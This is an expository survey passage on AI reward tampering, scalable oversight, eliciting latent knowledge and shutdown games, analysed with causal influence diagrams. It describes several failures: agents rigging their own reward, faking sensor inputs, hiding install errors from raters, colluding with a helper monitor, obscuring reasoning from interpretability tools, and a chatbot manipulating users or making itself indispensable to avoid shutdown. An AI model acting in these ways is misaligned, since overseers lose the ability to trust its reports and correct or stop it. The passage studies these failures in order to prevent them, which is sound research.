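A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference to the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate functions weighted by their probabilities. This has to hold from every point in the history onwards. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment settles the probabilities of the reward functions and the agent's history serves only as evidence about which environment it is in. In symbols, for a reward function R, a history h and possible environments μ,

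P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker's reward function will yield 10 and the doctor's will yield 1. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can rig the process by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother. The child would do so even if asking her carried a penalty of 1, since 9 is more than 1. Yet by either career's standard, the child would have done better to ask the father and avoid the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead an optimal agent to make this kind of choice, giving up reward with certainty by the standard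 of every function it might learn.

If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either one reveals a fact about the world. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, because the odds of each career are the same whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because whenever the parents would disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the career.

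An unriggable process can still allow serious manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win for its own side. Before the flip, it can take an action that makes it earn reward when the other side wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But the agent takes the action, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

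A riggable agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". The agent avoided them, stayed evenly split between the careers and went for the money. It valued this at 4.9, but earned −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. Collecting the stethoscope would have earned it 0.9 by the same function.

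Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who demands unriggability has to settle the rules of learning in advance. Everitt and Hutter partly address this drawback by making the agent ignore the effects of any later change to those rules, as in current-reward-function optimisation, so that it doesn't resist correction.

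### Feedback the agent did not affect

Armstrong and colleagues explain the remaining remedy with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function written in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own goal. A third agent is told to maximise what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put a note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what people would otherwise have written.

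Everitt and Hutter's version uses a safe policy, for example one trained to modest competence in a simulation. To score a plan, the agent predicts the states the plan would produce. It also infers what feedback it would have received under the safe policy, trains the reward model on that feedback, and applies the trained model to the predicted states. In the grid, a safe policy that stays in the left half can meet only the expert. Reward no longer depends on the actual feedback, so the agent gains nothing from the fool's feedback. The calculation is a nested counterfactual that includes an action's effect through the state but excludes its effect through feedback. These remedies share this form with other path-specific objectives.

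Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable this way, but the agent needs a causal model good enough to work out what would have happened under a safe policy, and someone has to choose that policy. The choice determines whose feedback counts. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, the parents' answers were independent coin flips, the safe policy led to the mother, and her answer was correct by stipulation. The counterfactual agent walked to her and received an average reward of 5.0. The ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and expected 5.2, but its reward was only 2.45 when scored by the mother's answers. If the safe policy had led to the father, asking him would not have been a mistake.

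### Faking the inputs

An agent can also falsify its sensor readings without tampering with the reward function or how that function is trained. The reward here depends on an observation of the state, so the agent can influence it along the path action → sensor → observation → reward. In this version of the grid, the reward function's input covers only the agent's tile and the eight around it. By visiting a special tile, the agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like pictures taped to a camera, and then walk to the goal area. Everitt and Hutter cite a real case in which an agent trained to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that human judges thought it was holding the object when it wasn't.

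An agent that navigates by the same camera the reward function uses has some reason to keep the view clear. It loses that reason if the reward function has its own camera.

Judging future observations by today's sensor would remove the path, just as judging future states by today's reward function does. But this requires a formula for how the world produces observations. Designers rarely have one, though they usually wrote the reward function themselves. Everitt and Hutter instead recommend basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the state, an idea from Bill Hibbard (2012). This removes the arrow from observation to reward. An agent with an accurate model of its surroundings can tell that it added the diamonds to the view, so they earn no reward.

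However, the agent's beliefs may be hard for people to read, and their format may change as the agent learns. The reward function has to depend on the belief that there is a diamond in the goal area, not the belief that the camera shows one. It must also use the agent's *present* beliefs about future states. If it used future beliefs, the agent could gain reward by deluding its later self. A designer who can't read the agent's beliefs could compute reward from the full history of actions and observations, which would include the visit to the special tile. The reward function would then have to detect the trick without using the agent's beliefs.

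### Decoupled approval

The remedies so far require the agent to have a sophisticated world model. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) changes the learning algorithm and needs no such model. A supervisor scores individual actions, taking long-term consequences into account, and the agent learns to choose the highest-scoring action at each step without planning for later scores.

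Normally the supervisor scores the action that the agent takes. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes the first and asks the supervisor to score the second, and that score changes only the probability of the second.

Suppose doing the task deserves a score of 1, while pressing a button deserves 0 but adds 4 to the next score the computer records. With ordinary approval, the button gets 4 and the task gets 1, so the agent learns to press the button. Now suppose a decoupled agent currently chooses each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, it has a one-half chance of having just pressed the button, so the recorded score is 2 too high on average. The task gets 3 and the button gets 2, so the task still scores 1 more than the button, which is the correct difference.

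The proof for policy-gradient learning, which adjusts action probabilities directly, uses the same idea. Let k be the action the agent asks about, s the state, π the policy and c the amount that tampering adds. The algorithm changes the policy in proportion to the recorded score times ∇ log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more probable. Because k is independent of the action taken, the average contribution of tampering is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second factor is always zero because probabilities sum to one, so tampering contributes nothing on average, even if the supervisor doesn't recognise it.

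Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The feedback passes through pairs of blocks. The distance between the blocks in a pair encodes a number, so the agent can alter its score by pushing them. In the main task, the "return" is the value of the apples collected.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
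| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The policy-gradient version tampered no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. However, ordinary approval already provided much of the improvement over standard training. Agents trained with it did not seek out blocks to move, but they threw the ones they met on the way to the apples, and decoupling helped with this remaining opportunism. *MONA* (2025) builds on the same division. To prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, it combines short-sighted optimisation with an overseer's estimate of how each action affects future prospects. It leaves single-step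 hacking to other methods.

The tampering detector fired in 98% of the episodes of a separate agent that tampered, but an agent trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

These experiments tested the method under favourable conditions, because the approval scores came not from people but from a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards. Each result also averages only two training runs. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise their own scores in particular. For example, a persuasive answer can influence its own score even if the assistant sends the user a different answer.

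### Routes missing from the diagram

Most of these remedies cut the path close to the reward, so they give some protection against routes designers overlooked. If future reward functions no longer affect how the agent scores a plan, it doesn't matter how many ways there are to alter them. The weak point is then whatever replaced the removed arrow, such as the stored copy of today's function, the specification of how feedback arises, or the safe policy.

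An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function can still have an incentive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter's result for such agents requires that the reward function have no direct effect on the rest of the world. If the reward program takes up memory that the agent needs for its task, the agent has an incentive to delete the program, even when judged by the current reward function. They also assume fixed time steps. An agent that could make the clock run faster while its rewards were high might collect more reward without changing anything represented in the diagram.

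The remedy based on the user's actual preferences assumes that the agent cannot change those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption and models a person whose reward function can change, partly because of what the AI system does. The same event can then be good by the person's earlier standard and bad by the later one. In Everitt and Hutter's diagram, this adds an arrow from the agent's actions to Θ\*, which restores the path the remedy was meant to remove. Better inference about what the user wants does not help, because even accurately inferred preferences may be a product of the agent's influence.

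### From a changed objective to a changed learner

Everitt and Hutter derive incentives from the objective they assume the agent maximises. Uesato and colleagues object that it is often unclear which objective, if any, a learning algorithm maximises, and their own method provides an example. The Q-learning version of decoupled approval corrects for requesting feedback on some actions more often than others. Removing this correction doesn't change the supervisor's scores, but the algorithm can then converge on a policy that tampers. In the apple task, removing it raised the tampering rate from 12% to 19%. A diagram showing only where the feedback comes from would not distinguish the two algorithms, so Uesato and colleagues analyse the learning updates themselves.

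As in the Q-learning example from Carey's thesis, the result also depends on which part of the system counts as the agent. Everitt and Hutter conclude that none of their agents gains by corrupting its own beliefs, but this applies when the planner and the world model count together as one agent. A planner trained separately against a learned world model often finds plans that score well only because the model is wrong. Everitt and Hutter think this failure may be less dangerous than the others, since a system that exploits errors in its own model usually becomes ineffective, whereas one that has tampered with its reward can still pursue the wrong goal competently.

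## Overseers who rely on helpers, interpretability tools or the system's own reports

A person who cannot judge an AI system's work without help might consult a second AI system, inspect the first system's internal states, or ask the first system what it knows. In most diagrams of these arrangements, the first system can still gain by influencing its overseer. A few designs remove that incentive, but removing it does not guarantee honest answers.

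### Sharing a reward that only the human knows

In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Hammond and colleagues draw one such game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a multi-agent influence diagram with three time steps. At each step, both players see the state of the world and act. Their actions and the current state determine the next state. That state and the human's preferences determine a reward, which only the human sees.

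Suppose the human takes out a teapot and the robot moves next. If we take all earlier moves as given, the robot has one decision left, so the single-player criteria apply. The path preferences → human's action → robot's action admits a response incentive on the preferences, so the robot may infer from the teapot that the human wants tea. The path robot's action → next state → reward admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state, so the robot may boil water. Designers want both incentives, because without the first the robot would ignore what people want, and without the second it would have no reason to do anything.

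The diagram has no arrow into the human's preferences, so it rules out an incentive to change them. As noted earlier, though, real preferences may be open to influence.

However, the same diagram admits an incentive for the robot to influence the human's *actions*. The robot's first action affects a state that the human sees before acting again, and the human's next action affects later rewards. Hammond and colleagues do not discuss this path, because in their analysis the human has already acted. Such influence is often harmless, as when a robot sets out cups so that the human will pour the tea.

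The assistance game removes the robot's incentive to win the human's approval for its own sake. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares the game with reward modelling, in which the human's preferences affect the reward only through feedback data. In the assistance game, an arrow runs directly from preferences to reward, as in Everitt and Hutter's remedy based on the user's actual preferences. A robot that tricks the human into praising bad tea therefore still gets the low reward for bad tea.

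However, developers cannot compute this reward for training because it depends on preferences that only the human knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as one algorithm for solving assistance games. That algorithm estimates the reward from the human's judgements, which puts those judgements back on the causal path to the reward.

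### A helper for the rater

In scalable oversight, a helper system reads the learner's work and advises the rater on what feedback to give. It might point out an error in a credible-looking summary or warn of an attempt at manipulation. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group in 2023, show that the path behaviour → human judgement → feedback remains with the helper in place. The helper also adds a path, behaviour → advice → human judgement → feedback, so the learner may now gain by deceiving the helper too.

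They accept that a helper may make deception harder. Extending the earlier example shows how much this can matter. In that example, a plain answer earns 0.7, and a persuasive one earns 0.5 for quality plus 0.4 for shifting the rater's opinion. The extended version adds a helper that sometimes spots the persuasion and then cancels the shift. It also adds a disguised answer, with quality 0.45 and the same shift, which the helper spots only one time in ten. The table gives average ratings.

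| Helper | Plain | Persuasive | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Spots ordinary persuasion 25% of the time | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Spots ordinary persuasion 75% of the time | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.81 |

If the disguised answer were unavailable, the better helper would make the plain answer optimal, and the assistant would answer plainly, as the developer wants. The instrumental control incentive on the rater's opinion would remain, so the graphical criterion cannot be used to detect this improvement.

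The disguised answer undoes the improvement and gives the system an incentive to influence the helper's advice. The disguised answer's rating would fall from 0.81 to 0.55 if the helper reacted to it as the better helper does to ordinary persuasion. For the plain answer to be optimal again, the helper would have to spot the disguise more than three times in eight. Ward and colleagues leave open whether a weaker system can do this for a stronger one.

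Everitt and colleagues group debate under scalable oversight with another proposal that has a quite different diagram. In debate, two systems argue for rival answers, and the one that convinces the user earns the reward. This lets a user reward advice on climate policy without waiting a century to see whether it worked. Each system's statements affect both the user's judgement and the opponent's replies, and the systems are trained entirely on how well they influence that judgement. The hope is that the opponent will expose bad arguments, but Everitt and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the winning answer is correct.

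In the supervised version of iterated distillation and amplification, a user breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to weaker systems, and combines their replies into an approximate answer. A stronger system then learns to reproduce that answer. There is no causal path from the stronger system's own answer to the user's judgement, but the system still learns to reproduce any mistakes in the approximate answer.

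### When the helper and the learner cooperate

A helper is useful only if it works against the learner, criticising as sharply as it can while the learner tries to leave nothing to criticise. Ward and colleagues ask what happens if the two cooperate instead. For example, the learner could plant a trivial flaw for the helper to report, and the helper could keep quiet about a serious one. With invented payoffs, the helper's first:

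| | Learner plants a trivial flaw | Learner plants none |
|---|---|---|
| Helper hides the serious flaw | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Helper reports the serious flaw | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains 1 by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where the overseer hears about the serious flaw.

That prediction depends on how the players reason. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, study a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. They distinguish three ways to compute the expected utility of a choice:

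- Causal decision theory intervenes on the action, computing E[U | do(D = d), observations]. The other agent's choice stays fixed, so the agent defects.
- Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, computing E[U | D = d, observations]. Cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate, so the agent cooperates.
- Functional decision theory intervenes on the mechanism node, computing E[U | do(policy = π)]. It treats the copy's policy as a consequence of the agent's own, so the agent compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

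The disagreement is about whether an arrow runs between two mechanism nodes, from one agent's policy to the other's. The arrow exists if changing a policy means changing what the program does wherever it runs. If changing a policy means altering one physical copy of the program, the other copy stays as it was, so there is no arrow, and the shared source code only explains why the two behave alike.

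The helper and learner could be in this position if both were copies of one model. Ward and colleagues add that the cooperation can arise without long-term planning, between agents that optimise only the current step. The agents do need goals that cooperation would serve, and training may or may not produce agents that reason in these ways. If developers trained the helper separately and it reasoned differently from the learner, each would have less reason to treat the other's policy as following from its own.

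### Reading the system's internal states

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. A rater with such a tool could mark an answer down because the network was planning to mislead, even if the answer looked fine. Ward and colleagues' diagram for this case is almost the same as the one for a helper and keeps the path through human judgement, but the advice now depends on the network's internals. If we label the internals as a decision (a choice that needs its own justification), the system also has an instrumental control incentive on the interpretation, because it could get a higher reward by obscuring its reasoning.

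This result depends on how developers use the tool. The incentive arises because the interpretation affects the feedback, which affects the reward. If developers read the interpretation only after training, no arrow leads from it to the training reward, and the criterion rules out the incentive. The incentive returns if they retrain the model whenever they dislike what they read. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some interpretability tools out of training, though they can then correct less during training.

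### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater often sees only a log or summary of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches the system in that case. In the paper's model, the rater forms a belief about what happened from the available observations and tends to prefer whichever course of events seems more valuable under that belief. The learning algorithm assumes that the rater saw everything, so it trains the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

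In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards. It can use a command that logs any error or one that suppresses the error message. If the installation fails and the message is suppressed, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers. Stopping there is worth 0, a logged failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −(5 + r), where r is the extra harm of not knowing about the failure. The table sets r to 5 and shows how the rater values each outcome, depending on how strongly a log with no error makes the rater suspect a hidden failure.

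| What happened | True value | Rater's estimate, 20% suspicion | Rater's estimate, 80% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the drivers | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −10 | −2 | −8 |

At 20% suspicion, hiding a failure looks better than logging it, so the assistant learns to hide errors. This happens whenever suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is one half here.

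A more suspicious rater removes this problem but can cause another. Suppose CUDA is so unlikely to install that the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. At 80% suspicion, stopping looks worse to the rater than a visible failure, so the assistant attempts the CUDA installation anyway to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, a policy makes the rater overestimate its results by more, on average, than the best policy does, while looking at least as good. In overjustification, it gives up real value to make the rater underestimate its results by less. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not actually the best, it must show at least one of these failures.

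The proof needs little more than subtraction. For any policy,

average estimated value − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The trained policy's estimated value is at least as high as the best policy's, but its true value is lower. Estimated value minus true value is therefore larger for the trained policy, so its average overestimate is larger, its average underestimate is smaller, or both.

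The theorem assumes unlimited comparison data, observations fully determined by the state, and a rater who does not know the system's policy. An ideal reasoner who knew both the policy and the environment would estimate the policy's value correctly on average, even without seeing any logs, so the problem would disappear. The definition of deceptive inflation refers only to errors and appearances, so a policy can meet it without any intention to deceive.

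If developers know what raters believe when they see each log, they can correct for the raters' mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes crediting feedback to the behaviour the rater *believes* occurred. If a rater wrongly thinks a robot hand grasped a ball, the praise should count towards grasping balls, not towards what the hand actually did.

Lang and colleagues prove that this correction sometimes, but not always, recovers the true values up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the command would have suppressed errors. A learner can therefore infer from the ratings only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. It could conclude that succeeding with suppressed errors is very valuable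 and succeeding with normal logging has little value, which would bring back the habit of hiding errors. More ratings of the same kind would not rule out this conclusion.

### Why an aligned assistant might also hide things

An assistant that shared the human's reward would often reveal errors. Emmons and colleagues describe a software installation that succeeds half the time on a machine with logging switched off. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it is not. Without a log, the human does best to skip the experiment and gets 0. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, because the human can then run the experiment only after a successful installation and get 0.5 on average.

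Yet the same assistant might also withhold information. Suppose a human asks for a list of ten software versions and will install one of those available. Only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software on the machine, and it can't send a message. Its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. Emmons and colleagues call this interference with the human's observations, because the shorter list contains less information than the full one for someone who doesn't know why versions are missing. Someone who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shorter list, since every version on it will work.

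They prove that some best pair of policies always avoids interference in this wider sense, where the human takes the assistant's whole policy into account. The assistant also doesn't need to delete anything if it has a free and reliable channel to the human. But people make mistakes, which gives an assistant another reason to withhold information. In one example, a human must choose between two command options, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual reveals the exact values, while a short summary reveals only which option is better. If the human errs more often when the options seem close in value, as in a standard model of noisy choice, the human's choice is worth 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

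An incentive to control what the human sees is therefore not always a design flaw. But a developer who finds lines missing from a log can't tell helpful filtering from concealment without knowing the assistant's objective or its whole policy.

### Asking the system what it knows

A rater who cannot see everything could ask the system about the rest. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of training a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs its developers cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem with causal influence diagrams and proves a limit on what feedback can achieve.

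Their introductory diagram shows a system that answers questions about the weather. Arrows run into its answer from the question and from three measurements, such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine is another chance variable, with arrows to the measurements but none to the answer or the utility. The system may be able to infer from the measurements whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they cannot make the reward depend on it directly.

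Another diagram adds an evaluator to a system that predicts whether code is correct. The evaluator makes its own best guess from what it can observe, and the system earns 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. During training, the evaluator can tell whether the code is correct. On harder code it can't, so the diagram no longer has an arrow from correctness to the evaluator.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and rules accordingly is honest but not truthful. When a system is sufficiently capable and its observations settle the question, its honest answers are also the truthful ones. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a way to train honesty.

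But another policy, the *evaluation simulator*, can earn the same reward by answering with whatever the evaluator would believe. Suppose the evaluator judges all 1,000 training programs correctly but would miss the bugs in 30 of 100 harder programs that come later, while the system can recognise every bug.

| | Correct answers in training | Correct answers on harder code |
|---|---|---|
| Honest system | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 |
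| Evaluation simulator | 1,000 of 1,000 | 70 of 100 |

The theorem generalises this example. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere, and the training strategy is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training, then the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof has three steps:

1. On the training data, rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour exactly the same policies.
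2. A system that pursues agreement everywhere is therefore optimal in training by either standard.
3. Outside training, where the evaluator errs, this system gives false answers even though it knows better. A strategy that might produce any optimal system might produce this one.

A companion theorem covers an evaluator that makes predictable mistakes during training. If the evaluator had predictably approved 20 buggy training programs, an honest system would earn 980 and a simulator 1,000, so every fully capable system would be a simulator. Mistakes the system cannot predict need not have this effect.

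In this model the evaluator's guess does not depend on the system's answer. No path runs from the answer through the evaluator's beliefs to the reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on those beliefs. But it can still learn to tell the evaluator what the evaluator would have believed anyway, so removing the incentive to influence an overseer does not ensure honesty. The same risk applies to supervised amplification, where the learner copies an answer it cannot influence.

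### Which assumptions a method could drop

Several of the theorem's assumptions make the developers' task easier, so dropping them would not help the developers. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of them, that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that the evaluator has a correct model of the world. They consider only questions about the value of a variable, not questions about causes, and they count only a single best guess as an honest answer, leaving aside reports of probabilities.

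The companion theorem and the result that honesty and truthfulness coincide hold for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility, provided that the best policy changes with the environment and the answer affects the utility only directly. The main theorem does not depend on these conditions.

Developers could try to drop the assumption that the reward depends only on what they can currently observe. Better instruments make hidden facts observable, as when a telescope let Johann Galle see Neptune, whose position astronomers had only inferred. But some facts that developers care about will probably always remain unobservable.

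Developers could also train the system on cases that fool the evaluator, such as bugs they planted. This would penalise a system that simulates the original evaluator. However, the people who planted the bugs are then part of the evaluation, and a system could learn to simulate them along with the evaluator. That system would still fail on bugs that neither they nor the evaluator knew about.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use simulation. It trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, tells the model which quality applies, and asks it at deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Training includes no ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate from better and worse ones. The theorem's difficulty applies here too, because models that agree about every evaluator in training could disagree about the ideal one.

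Indifference is the most promising assumption to drop. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Because this definition depends on what developers know, the theorem is weaker than its title suggests. It rules out certainty but doesn't estimate how likely a simulator is. A training method that always happened to produce honest systems would still fall under the theorem until somebody had grounds to expect that result.

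The system's answers are identical in training, so such grounds would have to come from something else. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. If a tool could identify what the system believes, developers could reward answers that match those beliefs, and a simulator would score worse wherever its beliefs differed from the evaluator's. But the tool's reading would then affect the reward, and Ward and colleagues found that this arrangement creates an incentive to obscure the system's reasoning, so the method would work only if fooling the tool were harder than being honest.

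*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second, honest persona to report on the model's behaviour. On an Anthropic benchmark of models with fictional reward hacks, the persona detected the hacks with 96% accuracy. It also often listed hacks when researchers activated it in an empty conversation, which it had never been trained to do. These results are encouraging because the hacks are not visible from outside. But another model generated the persona's training data, and the paper acknowledges that such data makes some reliance on shortcuts unavoidable. In addition, the researchers could check the reports only because they already knew which hacks the model had learned.

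## Shutdown instructions as a game between system and overseer

A shutdown button protects people only if someone presses it when they should and the system then stops. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put both events into one causal influence diagram and ask what else must hold for the human to end up no worse off. Carey's thesis calls such diagrams shutdown games. They have five steps:

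1. The system makes a first decision, which may affect what the overseer sees or what other software is running.
2. The overseer uses whatever information they have to request shutdown (H = 0) or let the system continue (H = 1).
3. The system makes a second decision, usually after seeing the request.
4. The system and any agents it has created either shut down (S = 0) or keep operating (S = 1).
5. The human receives a utility U, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

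Only the system is a player in the technical sense. The overseer follows a fixed rule, so the model can represent an overseer who is careless or easily influenced, but not one who adapts to the system.

Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Half its users enjoy the conversation and half would rather stop, and the chatbot doesn't know which are which. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who enjoys it and −1 to a user who doesn't, while shutdown is worth 0 to both. Users normally request shutdown if they want to stop. If the chatbot manipulates them, the users who enjoy the conversation request shutdown and those who want to stop don't.

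| Chatbot's policy | Users who enjoy it | Users who want to stop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave users alone and obey | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leave users alone and ignore requests | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manipulate and obey | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Manipulate and do the opposite | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A chatbot that ignores requests averages 0 only because the two groups are the same size. If six users in ten wanted to stop, the average would be −0.2. Manipulating users and then obeying them is worse than ignoring their requests, because the chatbot leaves the people who enjoy it and stays with those who don't.

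The button can also fail when the chatbot neither manipulates anyone nor refuses a request. Before the request arrives, the chatbot might start a second program that keeps messaging the user after the chatbot has stopped. Carey and Everitt allow for this by separating the system's decision to obey from the shutdown event S, which occurs only if everything the system has created stops too.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

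Carey and Everitt define three conditions. Let o stand for what the overseer observes, and U_{S=0} for the utility the human would get if the system shut down.

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the overseer requests shutdown, the system and its creations shut down.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | o] < E[U_{S=0} | o], then H = 0. The overseer requests shutdown whenever it is the better option, given what they can observe.
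- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the system down leaves the human no worse off than the neutral level.

Obedience is defined using an intervention, so it covers even requests the overseer would never make. A weaker version covers only requests that actually occur. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the overseer is vigilant. This property depends on the overseer as well as the system, so the same software could have it with one person but not with another.

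The main theorem is that every shutdown instructable policy gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. The proof divides the overseer's possible observations into two groups. In the first, shutdown is better than letting the system continue, so a vigilant overseer requests it, an obedient system complies, and the human gets the utility of shutdown. In the second, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution ensures that the right-hand side is at least 0.

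The guarantee fails if any one condition is missing:

- Without obedience, a chatbot could leave users alone but do the opposite of what they ask. It would stop for those who enjoy it and continue for the rest, an average of −0.5.
- Without vigilance, the chatbot could manipulate users and then obey them, which also averages −0.5.
- Without caution, it could make itself indispensable. Suppose it moves a user's only copies of important files into storage that disappears on shutdown. If shutdown now costs the user 3 and continuing costs 1, the user is right not to press the button, and ends up with −1.

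The theorem concerns an average, so it allows a system to harm some people if it helps others enough. It also allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant overseer might still prefer to leave it on.

### Why the system should obey even when it knows best

The chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask also averages 0.5. Its manipulation reverses their requests, so by doing the opposite it always stops for the right people. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever it should, whatever the overseer requests. Shutdown alignment and caution together also guarantee an expected utility of at least 0, and they don't require constant supervision.

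However, this chatbot depends on being right about how people respond to manipulation. If users learned to see through the manipulation and asked for what they wanted, the chatbot would keep reversing their requests, and the average would fall to −0.5. An obedient chatbot that left users alone would still average 0.5.

Carey and Everitt generalise this using non-obstruction, a property Alexander Turner proposed in 2020. A policy is non-obstructive if the human would do at least as well with it as with shutdown, even after specified changes in what the human wants and how they give instructions. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Caution is not required, because keeping an indispensable system running can still be better than shutting it down.

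### Which algorithms meet the conditions

Carey and Everitt compare three existing methods with one of their own.

| Method | What the system maximises | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Task reward, with compensation for shutdown | Only for requests that occur, if it can still stop | Assumed | Assumed |
| Causal indifference | Task reward if told to continue, plus shutdown reward if told to stop | Yes, if any policy can obey | Assumed | Assumed |
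| Assistance game | The human's utility, which it has to infer | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Constrained optimisation | Any reward, subject to the three conditions | Required | Required | Required |

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, makes the system's expected reward the same whether or not it receives a shutdown request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gets a reward of 10 for finishing a task and 0 for being shut down, and that blocking a shutdown request reduces its reward by 1. A system that expects a request will block it, because 9 is more than 0. If the designer adds 10 in compensation for shutdown, the system gets 10 whether it finishes the task or is shut down, so it has no reason to block the request and get 9.

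But a system with this objective chooses its first action as if the stop request will never come. If launching a helper program that nobody can stop raises the task reward from 10 to 12, the system launches it. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, corrects this. The system scores each plan twice, once as if the overseer had told it to continue and once as if they had told it to stop, and adds the scores. With a penalty of 100 for leaving anything running after a stop request, launching the helper scores 12 − 100 = −88, while not launching it scores 10.

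Both methods remove the instrumental control incentive on the request. They guarantee vigilance only if we also assume that a system with nothing to gain from influencing the request won't disrupt it anyway. Carey and Everitt give a counterexample in which the system's reward includes a bonus for a manipulative act. Half the time, the act stops a user who wants shutdown from asking for it. Under either method, the system manipulates the user to collect the bonus and then obeys. As a result, a quarter of all users want shutdown but don't request it. Carey and Everitt report an average utility of −1/4, which is consistent with payoffs of 1 for wanted operation and −3 for unwanted operation, but not with the payoff formula printed with the example.

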